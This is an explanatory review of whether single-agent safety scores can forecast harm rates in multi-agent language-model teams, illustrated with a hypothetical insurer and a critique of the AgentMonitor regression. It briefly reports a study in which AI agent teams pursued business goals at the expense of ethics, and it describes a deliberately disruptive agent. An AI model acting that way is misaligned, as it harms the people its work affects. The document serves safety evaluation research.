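# Predicting the Safety of Multi-Agent AI Systems from Measurements of Single Agents

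## What is predicted, from what, and how success is measured

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language-model agents that work on a task together and pass messages or finished work to one another. Developers mostly test agents one at a time and then deploy them in groups. If operators could use these tests to predict how a group will behave, they could judge a system before running it. Researchers have mostly studied whether such tests predict how well a group does its work, and less often whether they predict the harm it does.

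In a hypothetical example, an insurer wants to automate small claims with four agents. One reads the claimant's documents, one checks them against the policy, one decides what to pay, and one writes to the claimant and releases the money. The insurer has tested each agent alone on several hundred practice cases and given it a safety score, which is the share of cases in which it broke no rule. The scores are 99, 98, 97 and 99%. Nobody has run the four together yet, but the insurer has to decide whether to let them handle real claims.

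*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, recommends testing all four agents together. It also explains that this is a lot of work, because the number of states a group can be in grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and because testers have to repeat their runs when the same starting point does not always lead to the same result. If the insurer can choose among three models for each role, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible groups but only 12 pairings of a model with a role. Ruling out a harm rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a harmful one (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Testing every group to that standard would take about 24,000 runs, while testing every pairing would take 3,600, which is why forecasting a group's safety from tests of single agents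 is appealing.

### Agents, teams and arrangements

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and usually tools, which acts over several steps. Reid and colleagues count a model as an agent only if the software around it lets it repeatedly plan, act and observe the outcome, which excludes a model that answers one prompt and stops.

A team, usually called a "multi-agent system" in the literature, is several agents that exchange messages or work products. The agents can all run the same model. If the insurer used one model in all four roles, it would still have four agents, because each would have its own instructions, tools and record of what it has seen.

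A team's arrangement is everything about it except its models: the roles, the links between agents, the order of speaking, the shared memory and the division of the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formally define a team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* as a set of agents, a shared environment, a communication topology (who can reach whom) and an orchestration policy (how the agents' work is coordinated). They compare four arrangements. Independent agents work separately, and a final step merges their outputs. In a centralised team, everything passes through one coordinating agent. In a decentralised team, the agents talk to each other directly. A hybrid team combines a coordinating agent with direct communication between the others.

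The insurer's four agents form a chain, in which the paying agent depends on what the checking agent passes on. If the insurer instead gives the paying agent direct access to the claimant's documents, the arrangement changes, but the four safety scores on file stay the same.

### Three kinds of agent-level feature

An agent-level feature is any quantity that somebody measures or records for one agent. A per-agent safety score is a feature meant to measure how safely that agent behaves, usually when it works alone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, show how much goes into such a number. For customer-service tasks they set four constraints, among them that the agent must verify identity and must charge or refund the correct amount. An LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of other models, reads the record of each task and looks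 for violations. The worst violation in a task gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight in those tasks).

An agent that commits a medium violation in 4% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, the same as an agent that commits a severe violation in 2% of its tasks. An operator who sees only this score cannot tell which agent they are about to deploy, and the difference matters a good deal if the agent releases money. Rabanser and colleagues also list the judge as a limitation, since it is itself a model with reliability problems.

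Another kind of feature is a grade that a judge gives an agent after reading what it wrote during a team run. *AgentMonitor* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) built a predictor partly on such grades. They reflect how an agent handles what other agents send it, which a solo test leaves out, but the team has to run first. It is also hard to tell whose behaviour a grade describes. If the checking agent passes on a garbled summary and the paying agent acts on it, the paying agent's low grade is partly due to the checking agent's error.

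The insurer also knows configuration facts, such as which model the agent runs or how many other agents it can reach, as soon as the design is written. These facts can be informative, but they don't describe how the agent behaves. Solo scores are therefore the only measurements of an agent's conduct that exist before the team's first run. They include benchmark scores for ability, although those don't directly measure safety.

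### Task performance and harm

Task performance is how well the team does its job, such as the share of claims it settles correctly. The team harm rate is the share of the team's runs whose final result or actions meet a stated criterion of harm. That criterion has to be set before the rate is measured. For the insurer, it might be paying the wrong person or releasing medical details to someone with no right to them.

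The violation rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per action or per run. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) evaluates the joint trajectory, meaning all the agents' actions and the messages between them, and marks each action 1 if it violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise. Suppose each of the insurer's four agents takes 25 actions per claim, and exactly one of those 100 actions is a violation every time. Then 1% of actions are violations, but 100% of runs contain one. Marking actions individually would also miss some harms. For example, the reading agent might put a diagnosis into shared memory, and the writing agent might then quote it in a letter to a repair shop, even though each agent's rules permit what it did.

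Harm has to be forecast separately from performance, because an operator who knows that a team will perform well still knows little about its harm rate. A team that settles every claim correctly may leak a medical file each time, and a team that never releases money makes no wrong payments but settles no claims. Evidence is also mixed on whether better performance comes with more harm or less. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics, averaged over consultancy and software tasks. Among single agents, Rabanser and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the most capable recent models from each provider following the constraints best.

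Harm is also harder to learn to predict than task success, because it is usually rarer. If a team succeeds half the time, 300 runs include about 150 successes and 150 failures, but at a harm rate of 1% they include only about three harmful cases. This is one reason to be careful with published predictors. Most of them, including those of Kim and colleagues and Chan and colleagues, forecast task scores, and their accuracy figures apply only to that outcome.

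### Measuring a forecast

Suppose the insurer's analysts predict harm rates for four candidate teams, and the insurer then runs all four in a test environment long enough to observe the true rates.

| Team | Predicted (%) | Observed (%) | Error | Error squared | Observed minus mean (25), squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 9 | 81 | 225 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 18 | 324 | 25 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 27 | 729 | 25 |
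| D | 4 | 40 | 36 | 1,296 | 225 |
| Sum | | | | 2,430 | 500 |

The Spearman rank correlation measures whether a forecast puts the teams in the right order. It replaces every value with its rank and compares the two lists. With n teams, and d the difference between a team's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Both lists run A, B, C, D, every d is zero, and ρ = 1, the highest possible value. (With only four teams this is weaker than it looks: a random ordering comes out perfect once in 24 tries.)

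Variance explained, written R², measures whether the forecast gets the amounts right. It compares the squared errors of the forecast with the squared errors of a lazy alternative, which is to predict the average of 25% for every team:

R² = 1 − 2,430 / 500 = 1 − 4.86 = −3.86.

R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that always predicts the average. The analysts' forecast has nearly five times the squared error of that baseline, so its R² is negative.

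Rank correlation is the right measure for choosing between teams. If the insurer has already decided to deploy one of the four, it would pick team A, which is the safest. Approving a team means comparing its forecast with a limit, so the forecast has to predict the rate of harm accurately, and R² is the better guide. If the insurer tolerates harm in at most 5% of runs, it would approve all four teams based on the forecast, but every team's actual rate of harm is at least twice the limit. The right limit depends on the stakes; Reid and colleagues accept that a higher failure rate may be tolerable where the possible harm is minor.

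R² also has a weakness, because it measures errors relative to how much the teams differ. Suppose four other teams have observed rates of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3%, and the forecast lists these rates in reverse order. Rank correlation is then −1 and R² is −3, yet no prediction is off by more than 0.3 percentage points, and an insurer with a 5% limit would correctly approve all four. Anyone approving a team should therefore also ask for the typical error in percentage points. They should also check how R² was computed, because some authors report the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient, which ignores scale. The forecast in the table would score a perfect 1 on that version.

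Real measurements also show that the level of predictions can improve without their order improving. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task, then checked whether stated confidence matched the actual success rate and whether it was higher on the tasks the agent got right. Confidence matched the success rate noticeably better in recent models. But on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, it did not get better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

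Multiplying the forecast in the table by ten would correct it, but the analysts could find that factor only after somebody had run the teams, and it may fail for the next team. A held-out test checks whether a predictor works on new cases. The researcher fits the predictor on some teams and scores it on models, tasks or arrangements that were not used in the fitting. Success is stronger evidence when the held-out cases differ more from those used in the fitting. A team with a new arrangement and a new task is a harder test than a fifth team with the same arrangement and one changed model, and it is closer to what the insurer faces.

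Kim and colleagues provide a real example, using a regression to predict task performance. They fitted it to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with an R² of 0.463 on the data used for fitting and 0.373 on held-out combinations. The regression also identified the best of five arrangements, one of which was a lone agent, for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice. They then tested it on three newer models that were not in the fitting data. Its predicted success rates were off by a respectable 7.7 percentage points on average, but it chose the wrong arrangement for all three models. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best, with a success rate of 56%, but they reached 39%, 44% and 40%, and a centralised or decentralised team did better in each case.

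### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence can help show whether solo scores predict team outcomes, but each answers only part of the question. Probability theory sets limits on what any set of scores could reveal. Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue from computability theory, in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together, but such a result doesn't show how common those teams are. Regression models fitted to many team runs estimate how much of the variance in outcomes can be explained, but only for teams like those in the data. Experiments that run a model alone and then in a team on the same task isolate the team's effect. If that effect differs from model to model, no fixed correction to the solo score will work. Experiments that rearrange the same agents measure what solo scores can't predict, since the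 scores stay constant while the outcome changes. Correlations across models directly test whether better-scoring models make better or safer teams, but usually on only a few models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* covers eight, and finds that OpenAI's o3 reaches 17% of the best possible collective performance while the weaker o3-mini reaches 50%. Some researchers measure an agent's response function, the probability that it takes an action given what it sees other agents do, and use it to calculate how a whole group behaves. The calculation becomes less reliable the more the group's situations differ from those tested. Records of running systems are the only source on harm in actual use, but they are scarce, and Reid and colleagues point out that public databases collect mainly dramatic cases and miss the subtler failures that companies discover internally.

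## How much agent scores could explain in principle

Probability theory limits how precisely the insurer can predict the team harm rate from the four agents' scores. Suppose for simplicity that each agent breaks its rules on 5% of claims, both alone and in the team. Out of 1,000 claims, each agent fails on 50. If all four fail on the same 50 claims, at least one agent fails on 5% of claims. If no two agents fail on the same claim, at least one fails on 20%. Both patterns are consistent with the scores. If failures are independent, so that one agent's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, at least one agent fails on 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5% of claims.

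The chance that all four agents fail on the same claim lies between 0 and 5%. Under independence it is about 1 in 160,000.

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For m agents,

highest failure rate ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ sum of the failure rates (at most 1)

sum of the failure rates − (m − 1) (at least 0) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ lowest failure rate.

Both ends of each range can occur, so narrowing the ranges requires knowing more than the failure rates. The ranges also widen quickly as agents get worse. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), if four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the chance that all four succeed together could be zero.

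### Ways to combine the same scores

The insurer's own agents have failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 1%. An analyst could turn these into a forecast in several ways, each right only if harm arises in a particular way.

| What the analyst does | Forecast harm rate | When the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the failure rates | 1.75% | One agent, picked at random, handles each claim alone, and its failure causes harm |
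| Takes the worst failure rate | 3% | Any failure causes harm, and the other agents fail only on claims where the weakest one also fails |
| Multiplies the pass rates and subtracts from 1 | 6.8% | Any failure causes harm, and failures are independent |
| Adds the failure rates | 7% | Any failure causes harm, and no two agents fail on the same claim |
| Multiplies the failure rates | 0.000006% | Only a failure of all four agents causes harm, and failures are independent |

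The highest forecast is more than a million times the lowest, although every row uses the same scores. Real teams usually mix these patterns. In the insurer's chain, a misread document might lead to a wrong payment only if the checking agent also misses the error, while the paying agent and the writing agent can each do harm alone. The analyst has to know this arrangement to calculate the harm rate, which would be 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.02) × 0.97 × 0.99 = 4.0% if the agents fail independently.

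### Agents that fail together

Multiplying agents' scores is popular because it needs no other data, but agents that run the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. Each agent had a contract listing the conditions its behaviour had to meet, and code rather than an LLM judge checked compliance. When both agents ran the same model, they both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. These agents passed about 61% of the time, so both failed on roughly 37% of tasks, whereas multiplying their failure rates gives 15%.

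Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent works on what the first one sends. But the association fell significantly when the second agent used a different model, so sharing a model accounts for at least part of it. Using a different model from another vendor made no significant further difference.

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured the same tendency in debates. They gave exam questions and maths problems to teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The agents first answered separately, then revised twice after seeing what the others had written. In teams of 30, the correlation between one agent being right and another being right was 0.91 to 0.92 on all three question sets. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for every agent. Adjusted for difficulty,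 it was 0.74 on a set of hard multiple-choice questions and 0.50 on graduate-level science questions. The adjustment did not work for the maths problems.

The paper also gives values of 0.56 and 0.85 for debate, which come from a curve fitted to the variety of the agents' answers. These values are not correlations between errors, because two agents can give different answers that are both wrong.

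On the multiple-choice questions, the correlation was already 0.96 before the agents exchanged any messages, so debate is not its main cause either. A standard formula from survey statistics, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), converts a correlation ρ among N agents into an equivalent number of independent agents. For 30 agents and a correlation of 0.92, the result is 1.1. Teams that mixed three model families gave somewhat more varied answers, but on the multiple-choice questions the effective number of different answers rose only from 1.12 to 1.34.

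Correlated failures make some teams safer than they would be if their agents failed independently, and others more dangerous. Take two agents that each fail on 5% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 between their failures. At least one fails on 5.4% of tasks, compared with 9.8% under independence, so the team is safer if any single failure causes harm. But both fail on 4.6% of tasks instead of 0.25%, or 18 times as often. If the insurer adds a second agent built on the same model to catch the first one's mistakes, the second agent may add very little protection.

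Measuring how often each pair of agents succeeds together helps predict how often the whole team will succeed, but doesn't determine the exact rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example where three agents each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The chance that all three succeed can still be anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5%. On real data from four-stage teams, they could guarantee a joint success rate of at least 25% from single and pairwise results, and at least 41% after adding results for groups of three.

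The insurer could collect such counts with little extra work by testing all four agents on the same practice cases and keeping the result of each case instead of only the total. Those counts would still leave out any failure that one agent causes in another. Both papers measured wrong answers or broken contracts, so their correlations may not apply to harm.

### Harm without a failing agent

Every calculation so far has treated harm as the result of at least one agent failing its own test. In general,

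team harm rate = P(harm, and at least one agent fails) + P(harm, and no agent fails).

In the example with four agents that each fail on 5% of claims, at most 20% of claims can end in harm that involves a failing agent, and none will if the other agents catch every mistake. But the scores put no useful cap on harm that arises while every agent passes. If all the failures fall on the same 5% of claims, the other 95% could all end in harm without any agent breaking a rule. The scores are therefore compatible with any team harm rate from 0 to 100%.

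*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal proof that safe agents can form an unsafe team. Each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules describe which capabilities together produce new ones. An agent is safe if no sequence of rules leads from its capabilities to a forbidden one. The proof uses two harmless capabilities and a single rule that combines them into a forbidden one. The diagnosis that ends up in a letter to the repair shop fits this pattern, since disclosing it takes both access to medical files and the ability to send letters. The problem can't arise if every rule needs only one capability, because the team can then reach only capabilities that some member could reach alone.

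The proof relies on the strong assumptions that agents pool their capabilities and never lose them, that the rules are deterministic, and that somebody has written down every rule and every forbidden outcome. It shows what a team could do but doesn't estimate how often the team would do it. Spera, who works at Minerva CQ and reports a provisional patent on the method, concedes that logicians and security researchers have long known the underlying phenomenon. In 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once, so the conditions for such failures are common, though this figure doesn't measure how often harm occurs.

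Spera's framework gives operators a practical way to check a proposed team without running it. They can pool the agents' capabilities, apply the rules until nothing new appears, and look for forbidden outcomes. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook, while listing every minimal dangerous combination in advance is much harder. The check requires a list of what each agent can do, which a safety score doesn't provide.

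Franco and Gershenson show that even a single agent is hard to certify. They count an agent as unsafe if it ever runs a program that behaves like one of a set of dangerous programs, and prove that no algorithm can decide whether every possible agent is safe. If context length, the size of values and running time are limited, the question can always be answered, but a tester who can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every possible context. A context of ten entries, each a digit from 0 to 9, would require just over ten billion trials. These worst-case results rule out proving safety by testing, but the insurer can still estimate how often its agents fail on ordinary claims.

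The strong version of the claim, in which every agent is flawless, has less experimental evidence behind it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that "Alignment does not compose", but concedes that none of the studies it cites established beforehand that the agents were perfectly aligned. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a formal account of teams that go wrong even though every agent is right. It attributes its impossibility results to missing information, so they would hold for agents of any intelligence.

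### When guarantees do carry over

Other researchers have worked out conditions under which safe agents do make a safe team. Bhardwaj and colleagues list four for a pair of agents, A and B, where A hands its work to B:

- A's output has a form that B accepts.
- A's guarantees, together with the conditions on the handoff, ensure everything that B's contract takes for granted.
- A's contract permits nothing that B's contract prohibits.
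- If A breaks a minor rule and recovers, the result still meets B's requirements.

If failures are also independent, meaning that A's compliance doesn't affect B's when the handoff is sound, the chance that the pair works correctly is at least A's pass rate times B's pass rate times the chance that the handoff is sound. Solo tests don't measure the handoff. In a chain of four agents, which has three handoffs, if each agent passes 95% of the time and each handoff is sound 99% of the time, the guaranteed success rate is 79%, compared with 81% if every handoff were sound.

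*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a stronger result for programs that learn by trial and error. The team is safe if each agent meets its own obligations and someone has first proved that those obligations together imply team safety. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) allows contracts to be combined if no two cover the same event.

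In all three cases, the designer writes the individual requirements with the team in mind. The insurer's tests would support such a guarantee only if they checked the right obligations, for example that the reading agent never puts a diagnosis where the writing agent can find it. Such a guarantee is also harder to establish for language models than for ordinary software because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, developers specify these agents in prompts, and the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different runs.

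### A ceiling on variance explained

Since agent scores alone don't determine a team's harm rate, an analyst might use data from past teams to learn how scores relate to harm rates. This can work well, but no method can predict harm rates from scores beyond a certain accuracy.

Suppose the analyst knows the agents' scores, s, and the true harm rate, H, of many teams. A predictor that uses only s must give the same forecast for every team with the same scores. If those teams have different harm rates, the forecast with the smallest squared error is their average, written E[H|s]. The variation in harm then splits into two parts:

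Var(H) = Var(E[H|s]) + E[Var(H|s)].

Var(E[H|s]) is the variation between groups of teams with different scores, and E[Var(H|s)] is the average variation among teams with the same scores. No predictor built on s can remove the variation among teams with the same scores, so

R² ≤ Var(E[H|s]) / Var(H).

The ceiling applies to both a simple average and a neural network with unlimited training data, although a predictor can beat it by chance on a small test set.

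For a worked example, suppose the insurer can run all its agents on model A or on model B, and can arrange them as a chain or around a shared memory. It has equal numbers of all four kinds of team, with these harm rates:

| | Chain | Shared memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The variance of the four rates around their average of 0.35 is 0.0275. The two models' averages each lie 0.05 from the overall average, which contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, or 9% of the variance. The averages for the two arrangements each lie 0.15 away, which contributes 0.0225, or 82%. The remaining 9% is the interaction between model and arrangement, which arises because replacing model A with model B raises the rate of harm by 20 percentage points in a chain but doesn't change it with a shared memory.

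At best, an analyst can use solo scores to identify which model a team runs, so the scores' R² cannot exceed 0.09. They could still help an insurer choose a model, since model A has the better solo score and is never worse than model B here. But the insurer would gain more from choosing the right arrangement, because model B does less harm in a chain than model A does with a shared memory.

The model can explain none of the variance in harm rates even when the choice of model matters a great deal. If model A's harm rates were 0.10 in a chain and 0.50 with a shared memory, and model B's were the reverse, both models would average 0.30 and the model's share of the variance would be zero. Yet switching models would change the harm rate by 40 percentage points in either arrangement.

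These shares also depend on which teams the analyst includes, even if the agents' behavior doesn't change. If 95% of the insurer's teams were chains and the four harm rates in the table stayed the same, the average harm rates would be 0.12 for model A and 0.31 for model B, and the ceiling for solo scores would rise from 9% to 66%. If all the teams were chains, the ceiling would be 100%. If they all used a shared memory, every team would have a harm rate of 0.50, so there would be no variance to explain.

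How much of a team's safety can be explained by agent scores depends on the mix of models and arrangements in the study, so no single figure applies generally. A study of many models in one arrangement will produce a much higher figure than a study of a few models in many arrangements. Arrangements can make a large difference in practice. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of four agents reviewing loan applications, and the approval rate of a team using a small model moved by more than 28 percentage points.

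### Noise and narrow ranges

The ceiling assumes exact scores, exact harm rates and a fixed population of teams. In practice, three statistical problems push R² lower still.

Scores contain noise because testers estimate them from a limited number of cases. At a failure rate of 2%, a score based on 300 cases has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the true failure rates of the candidate models have a standard deviation of 1 point, noise makes up about 40% of the variation in the measured scores. If the relationship between scores and harm is linear, this noise also lowers the highest achievable R² by about 40%.

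A narrow range of scores has a similar effect, and more testing doesn't help. Suppose that each extra point in the solo failure rate adds 2 points to the team harm rate, and that everything else about the teams adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' failure rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the scores explain 80% of the variance in harm. If the models are all well trained and the standard deviation is 1 point, the scores explain only 14%, even though each extra point of solo failure still adds 2 points to the team harm rate. A researcher who compares only the leading models could therefore conclude that solo safety hardly matters, when including some bad models would show that it matters a lot.

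Observed harm rates contain noise too. If a team does harm in 20% of runs and the analyst observes 30 runs, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. Suppose the teams' true rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then even perfect predictions of the true rates would reach an R² of only about 0.67 against the observed rates.

These losses multiply. If exact scores explained half the variance in true harm rates, the noise in the scores and harm rates from these examples would together reduce the measured R² to about 0.2. More test cases and more team runs would raise it towards 0.5, but not above it.

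## AgentMonitor: a regression on agent ratings and team structure

Testing how well features of agents predict a team's results requires running many teams and fitting a predictor to the outcomes. Chan and colleagues did this in 2024 and believe they were the first. They took the idea from scaling laws, which developers use to predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Their software, AgentMonitor, collects the features, and a regression uses them to predict how accurately a team answers benchmark questions. The paper also includes a separate experiment on harmful answers.

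### What AgentMonitor records

AgentMonitor wraps around each agent in a team and saves everything the agent receives and sends. A developer registers the agents with one line of code, and the team runs as before. An LLM judge then reads the records and gives each agent two scores from 0 to 10. The personal score measures how well the agent did its own job, and the collective score measures how much it helped the team reach its goal. A high personal score doesn't mean that an agent is safe. For example, one of the teams includes an agent whose prompt tells it to talk nonsense and disrupt the conversation. If it obeys, it should get a high personal score and a low collective score.

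The grading instructions blur this distinction because they also require the judge to consider the agent's effect on the whole team when giving the personal score. A disruptive agent that follows its prompt perfectly meets one criterion for the top grade and another for the bottom grade. In the data, the coder's two scores correlated more strongly with each other than with the measures of team structure.

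The other features describe the models and the links between agents. Chan and colleagues used a public leaderboard to give each agent a score for its model's capability, with 3 for Llama3-70B, 2 for Llama3-8B and 1 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Another feature measures how many pairs of agents run different models.

The rest treat the team as a graph, in which agents are nodes and messages run along the edges. They include the number of agents, the number of links, several averages of how central the agents are, and transitivity, which measures how often two agents with a common contact also contact each other:

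transitivity = 3 × number of triangles / number of connected triples.

The insurer's chain of four agents has three links and no triangles, so its transitivity is 0. If the reading agent also sent its notes directly to the paying agent, the reading, checking and paying agents would form a triangle, and transitivity would rise to 3 × 1 / 5 = 0.6.

Each agent also has a PageRank, a measure of importance that comes from web search. An agent ranks highly if it receives a lot of text from agents that themselves rank highly. With N agents, and wⱼᵢ the weight of the link from agent j to agent i,

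PR(i) = (1 − α)/N + α Σⱼ PR(j) × wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ,

where α is 0.85. The weights are counts of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the team has to run before anybody can calculate its agents' PageRanks.

Only the capability number comes from testing a model on its own, and it has just three possible values. The regression doesn't use a safety score from such tests.

### Five arrangements and three models

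Chan and colleagues designed five arrangements and gave each agent one of the three models, so an arrangement with four agents yields 3⁴ = 81 different teams.

| Arrangement | Agents | Possible teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coder, reviewer, tester | 27 |
| 2 | Coder, reviewer, tester, nonsense agent | 81 |
| 3 | Coder, reviewer, tester, web browser | 81 |
| 4 | Coder, modifier (who revises the code), reviewer, tester | 81 |
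| 5 | Executor (who writes and runs code), web browser | 9 |

The teams worked on 45 programming problems from HumanEval, 48 exam questions from MMLU and 48 school maths problems from GSM8K. Each data point pairs one team's features, averaged over the questions of one task, with the team's performance on that task.

The paper reports 1,796 data points without breaking them down. The table lists 279 teams, which gives 837 data points over three tasks, so something else must have varied. It may have been the model used for an extra agent that extracts the final answer from the conversation on MMLU and GSM8K. Varying that model could give up to 1,953 data points.

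At one run per question, the 1,796 data points require more than 80,000 team runs, yet they cover only five arrangements and three tasks. The regression therefore has plenty of data on the effect of changing one agent's model, but very little on the effect of changing the arrangement.

### How the regression works

The regression uses XGBoost, a popular program for fitting boosted trees. A single regression tree sorts teams into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the coder's collective score is above 6. For each group, it predicts roughly the average result of the training teams in that group. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each of which predicts the errors left by the trees before it. If the first tree predicts 60% for teams that actually reach 70%, the next tree is trained to predict the missing 10 points. The program usually adds only a fraction of each correction,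 which reduces the risk of fitting noise.

Trees suit this problem because they can represent interaction effects. For instance, a strong reviewer might help only when the coder is weak, and a tree can split teams by the coder's strength and then split the weak-coder teams by the reviewer's. But trees can't continue a trend beyond the training data. If the largest team in the data has four agents, they give a team of ten the same prediction as an otherwise identical team of four.

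### Familiar and unfamiliar teams

Chan and colleagues split the data points at random into a training set and a test set. On the test set, the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and observed performance was 0.89. In harder tests, which left one whole arrangement or task out of the training data, the correlation averaged about 0.58. If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.89 means that the regression identifies the better of two random teams about 86% of the time. At 0.58 it does so about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

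The random split is easy because most test teams have similar teams in the training set. In a four-agent arrangement, each team has eight neighbours that differ from it in only one agent's model. If four fifths of the data are used for training, the training set contains about six of those neighbours on average. The regression can then do well by giving a team roughly the same score as its neighbours, without capturing why some teams work better than others.

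Pooling the tasks may also inflate the correlation. Suppose the three tasks had equal numbers of teams and differed so much in difficulty that their scores never overlapped. A predictor that could identify only a team's task would place each team in the correct third of the ranking and order the teams within each third at random. Its expected rank correlation would be 1 − 1/3² ≈ 0.89. Real scores probably overlap, and correlations within single tasks were also fairly high, so differences in difficulty can't fully explain the result. But the pooled correlation was higher than the average within tasks. Chan and colleagues conclude that what the regression learns on one task helps on another, but differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern.

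The drop to 0.58 matters most to someone who, like the insurer, is building a new team with an arrangement and task that nobody has run before. Even the harder tests probably overstate how accurate the predictions would be for such a team. Chan and colleagues set out to predict the performance of a new team on an unseen task, but each of their tests changes only the arrangement or only the task.

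The regression did noticeably worse than its average of 0.58 when the held-out arrangement was the one that adds a web browser to the coder, reviewer and tester, and when the held-out task was HumanEval. Unfamiliar roles don't explain the first case, because all four roles also appear in other arrangements. An insurer couldn't know in advance whether its own team was one of the hard cases.

More recent evidence suggests that roles deserve more attention than links when the task changes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) examined teams with roles and links that automated methods had adapted to a particular kind of task. Replacing the roles with ones from another domain lowered accuracy by 13.00 percentage points on average, while replacing the links lowered it by 1.24 points. AgentMonitor measures a team's links in many ways but captures the team's roles only indirectly,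 through the judge's grades.

Chan and colleagues also report that the median error was close to zero in every setting, including the held-out ones, and take this as a sign that most predictions were close to the observed values. But a median near zero shows only that the regression overestimated about as often as it underestimated. Predictions that were 20 points too high for half the teams and 20 points too low for the other half would also have a median error of zero. The paper does not report R², which would have revealed errors like these.

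When Chan and colleagues trained and tested the regression on one task at a time, it ranked teams least accurately on HumanEval, but its prediction errors were smaller there than on the other two tasks. This would happen if the teams' HumanEval scores were close together.

### Reading a run instead of forecasting it

The judge grades the same runs whose results the regression predicts, which makes the task much easier than forecasting from solo tests. If a team gets lucky on its 48 questions, its accuracy rises, and its grades probably rise too, because the judge has read the good answers. Luck can change accuracy noticeably, since the standard error on 48 questions is about 7 percentage points at an accuracy of 50%. The regression's measured performance therefore partly reflects luck that wouldn't carry over to new questions.

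A judge that reads the whole conversation can also partly mark the answers. The grading prompts don't contain the correct answers, but a capable model can often tell whether a short program or a school maths solution is right. The 0.89 may therefore partly measure how well one language model marks the work of others. Chan and colleagues don't report how well the regression works without the judge's grades. The insurer would need that figure because it has no grades before the first run.

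AgentMonitor could still help monitor a team whose answers are hard to check. It could also save money by showing after a few questions that a team is doing badly. To test this, Chan and colleagues calculated the features from only a fraction of each task's questions. With 10% of the questions, about five per task, the rank correlation was still around 0.82.

That figure comes from a favourable sample, because before the experiment Chan and colleagues removed every test case on which the regression, using all the questions, had missed the true score by 0.05 or more. They reasoned that poorly predicted cases would make it hard to see what the features contribute. But an operator can't select cases this way, because checking whether a prediction is within 0.05 requires the final score. The correlation for ordinary teams after five questions is probably lower. The paper also doesn't compare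 the regression with a simpler predictor, the team's own accuracy on those five questions, which is available where the answers are known.

In the same experiment, features calculated from few questions tended to be lower than those from the full set, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the judge underestimated some of them. A small random sample should make average grades noisier, but not systematically lower. The first few questions may therefore make a team look worse than it is, and an operator would need to correct for that before stopping a run early.

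The amount of training data the regression needs is more encouraging. Chan and colleagues trained it on growing shares of the training set, and accuracy levelled off once they used about half of the set. If the full training set contains four fifths of the data, roughly 700 data points would have been enough. But this result comes from the random split, where extra data points mostly describe teams similar to those already in the training set. It doesn't show how many different arrangements a developer would need data on to predict a new one.

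The features are also hard to turn into rules for individual agents. For arrangement 1 on GSM8K, Chan and colleagues plotted the most and least important features against the team's score, and for most of them, higher values didn't consistently go with higher scores. This is a visual impression from one arrangement and one task, but it is a reason not to require every agent to reach a minimum grade or assume that a better-graded agent makes a better team. XGBoost's importance scores don't help either, because they measure how much the regression relies on a feature, not how much the team would improve if a developer changed it.

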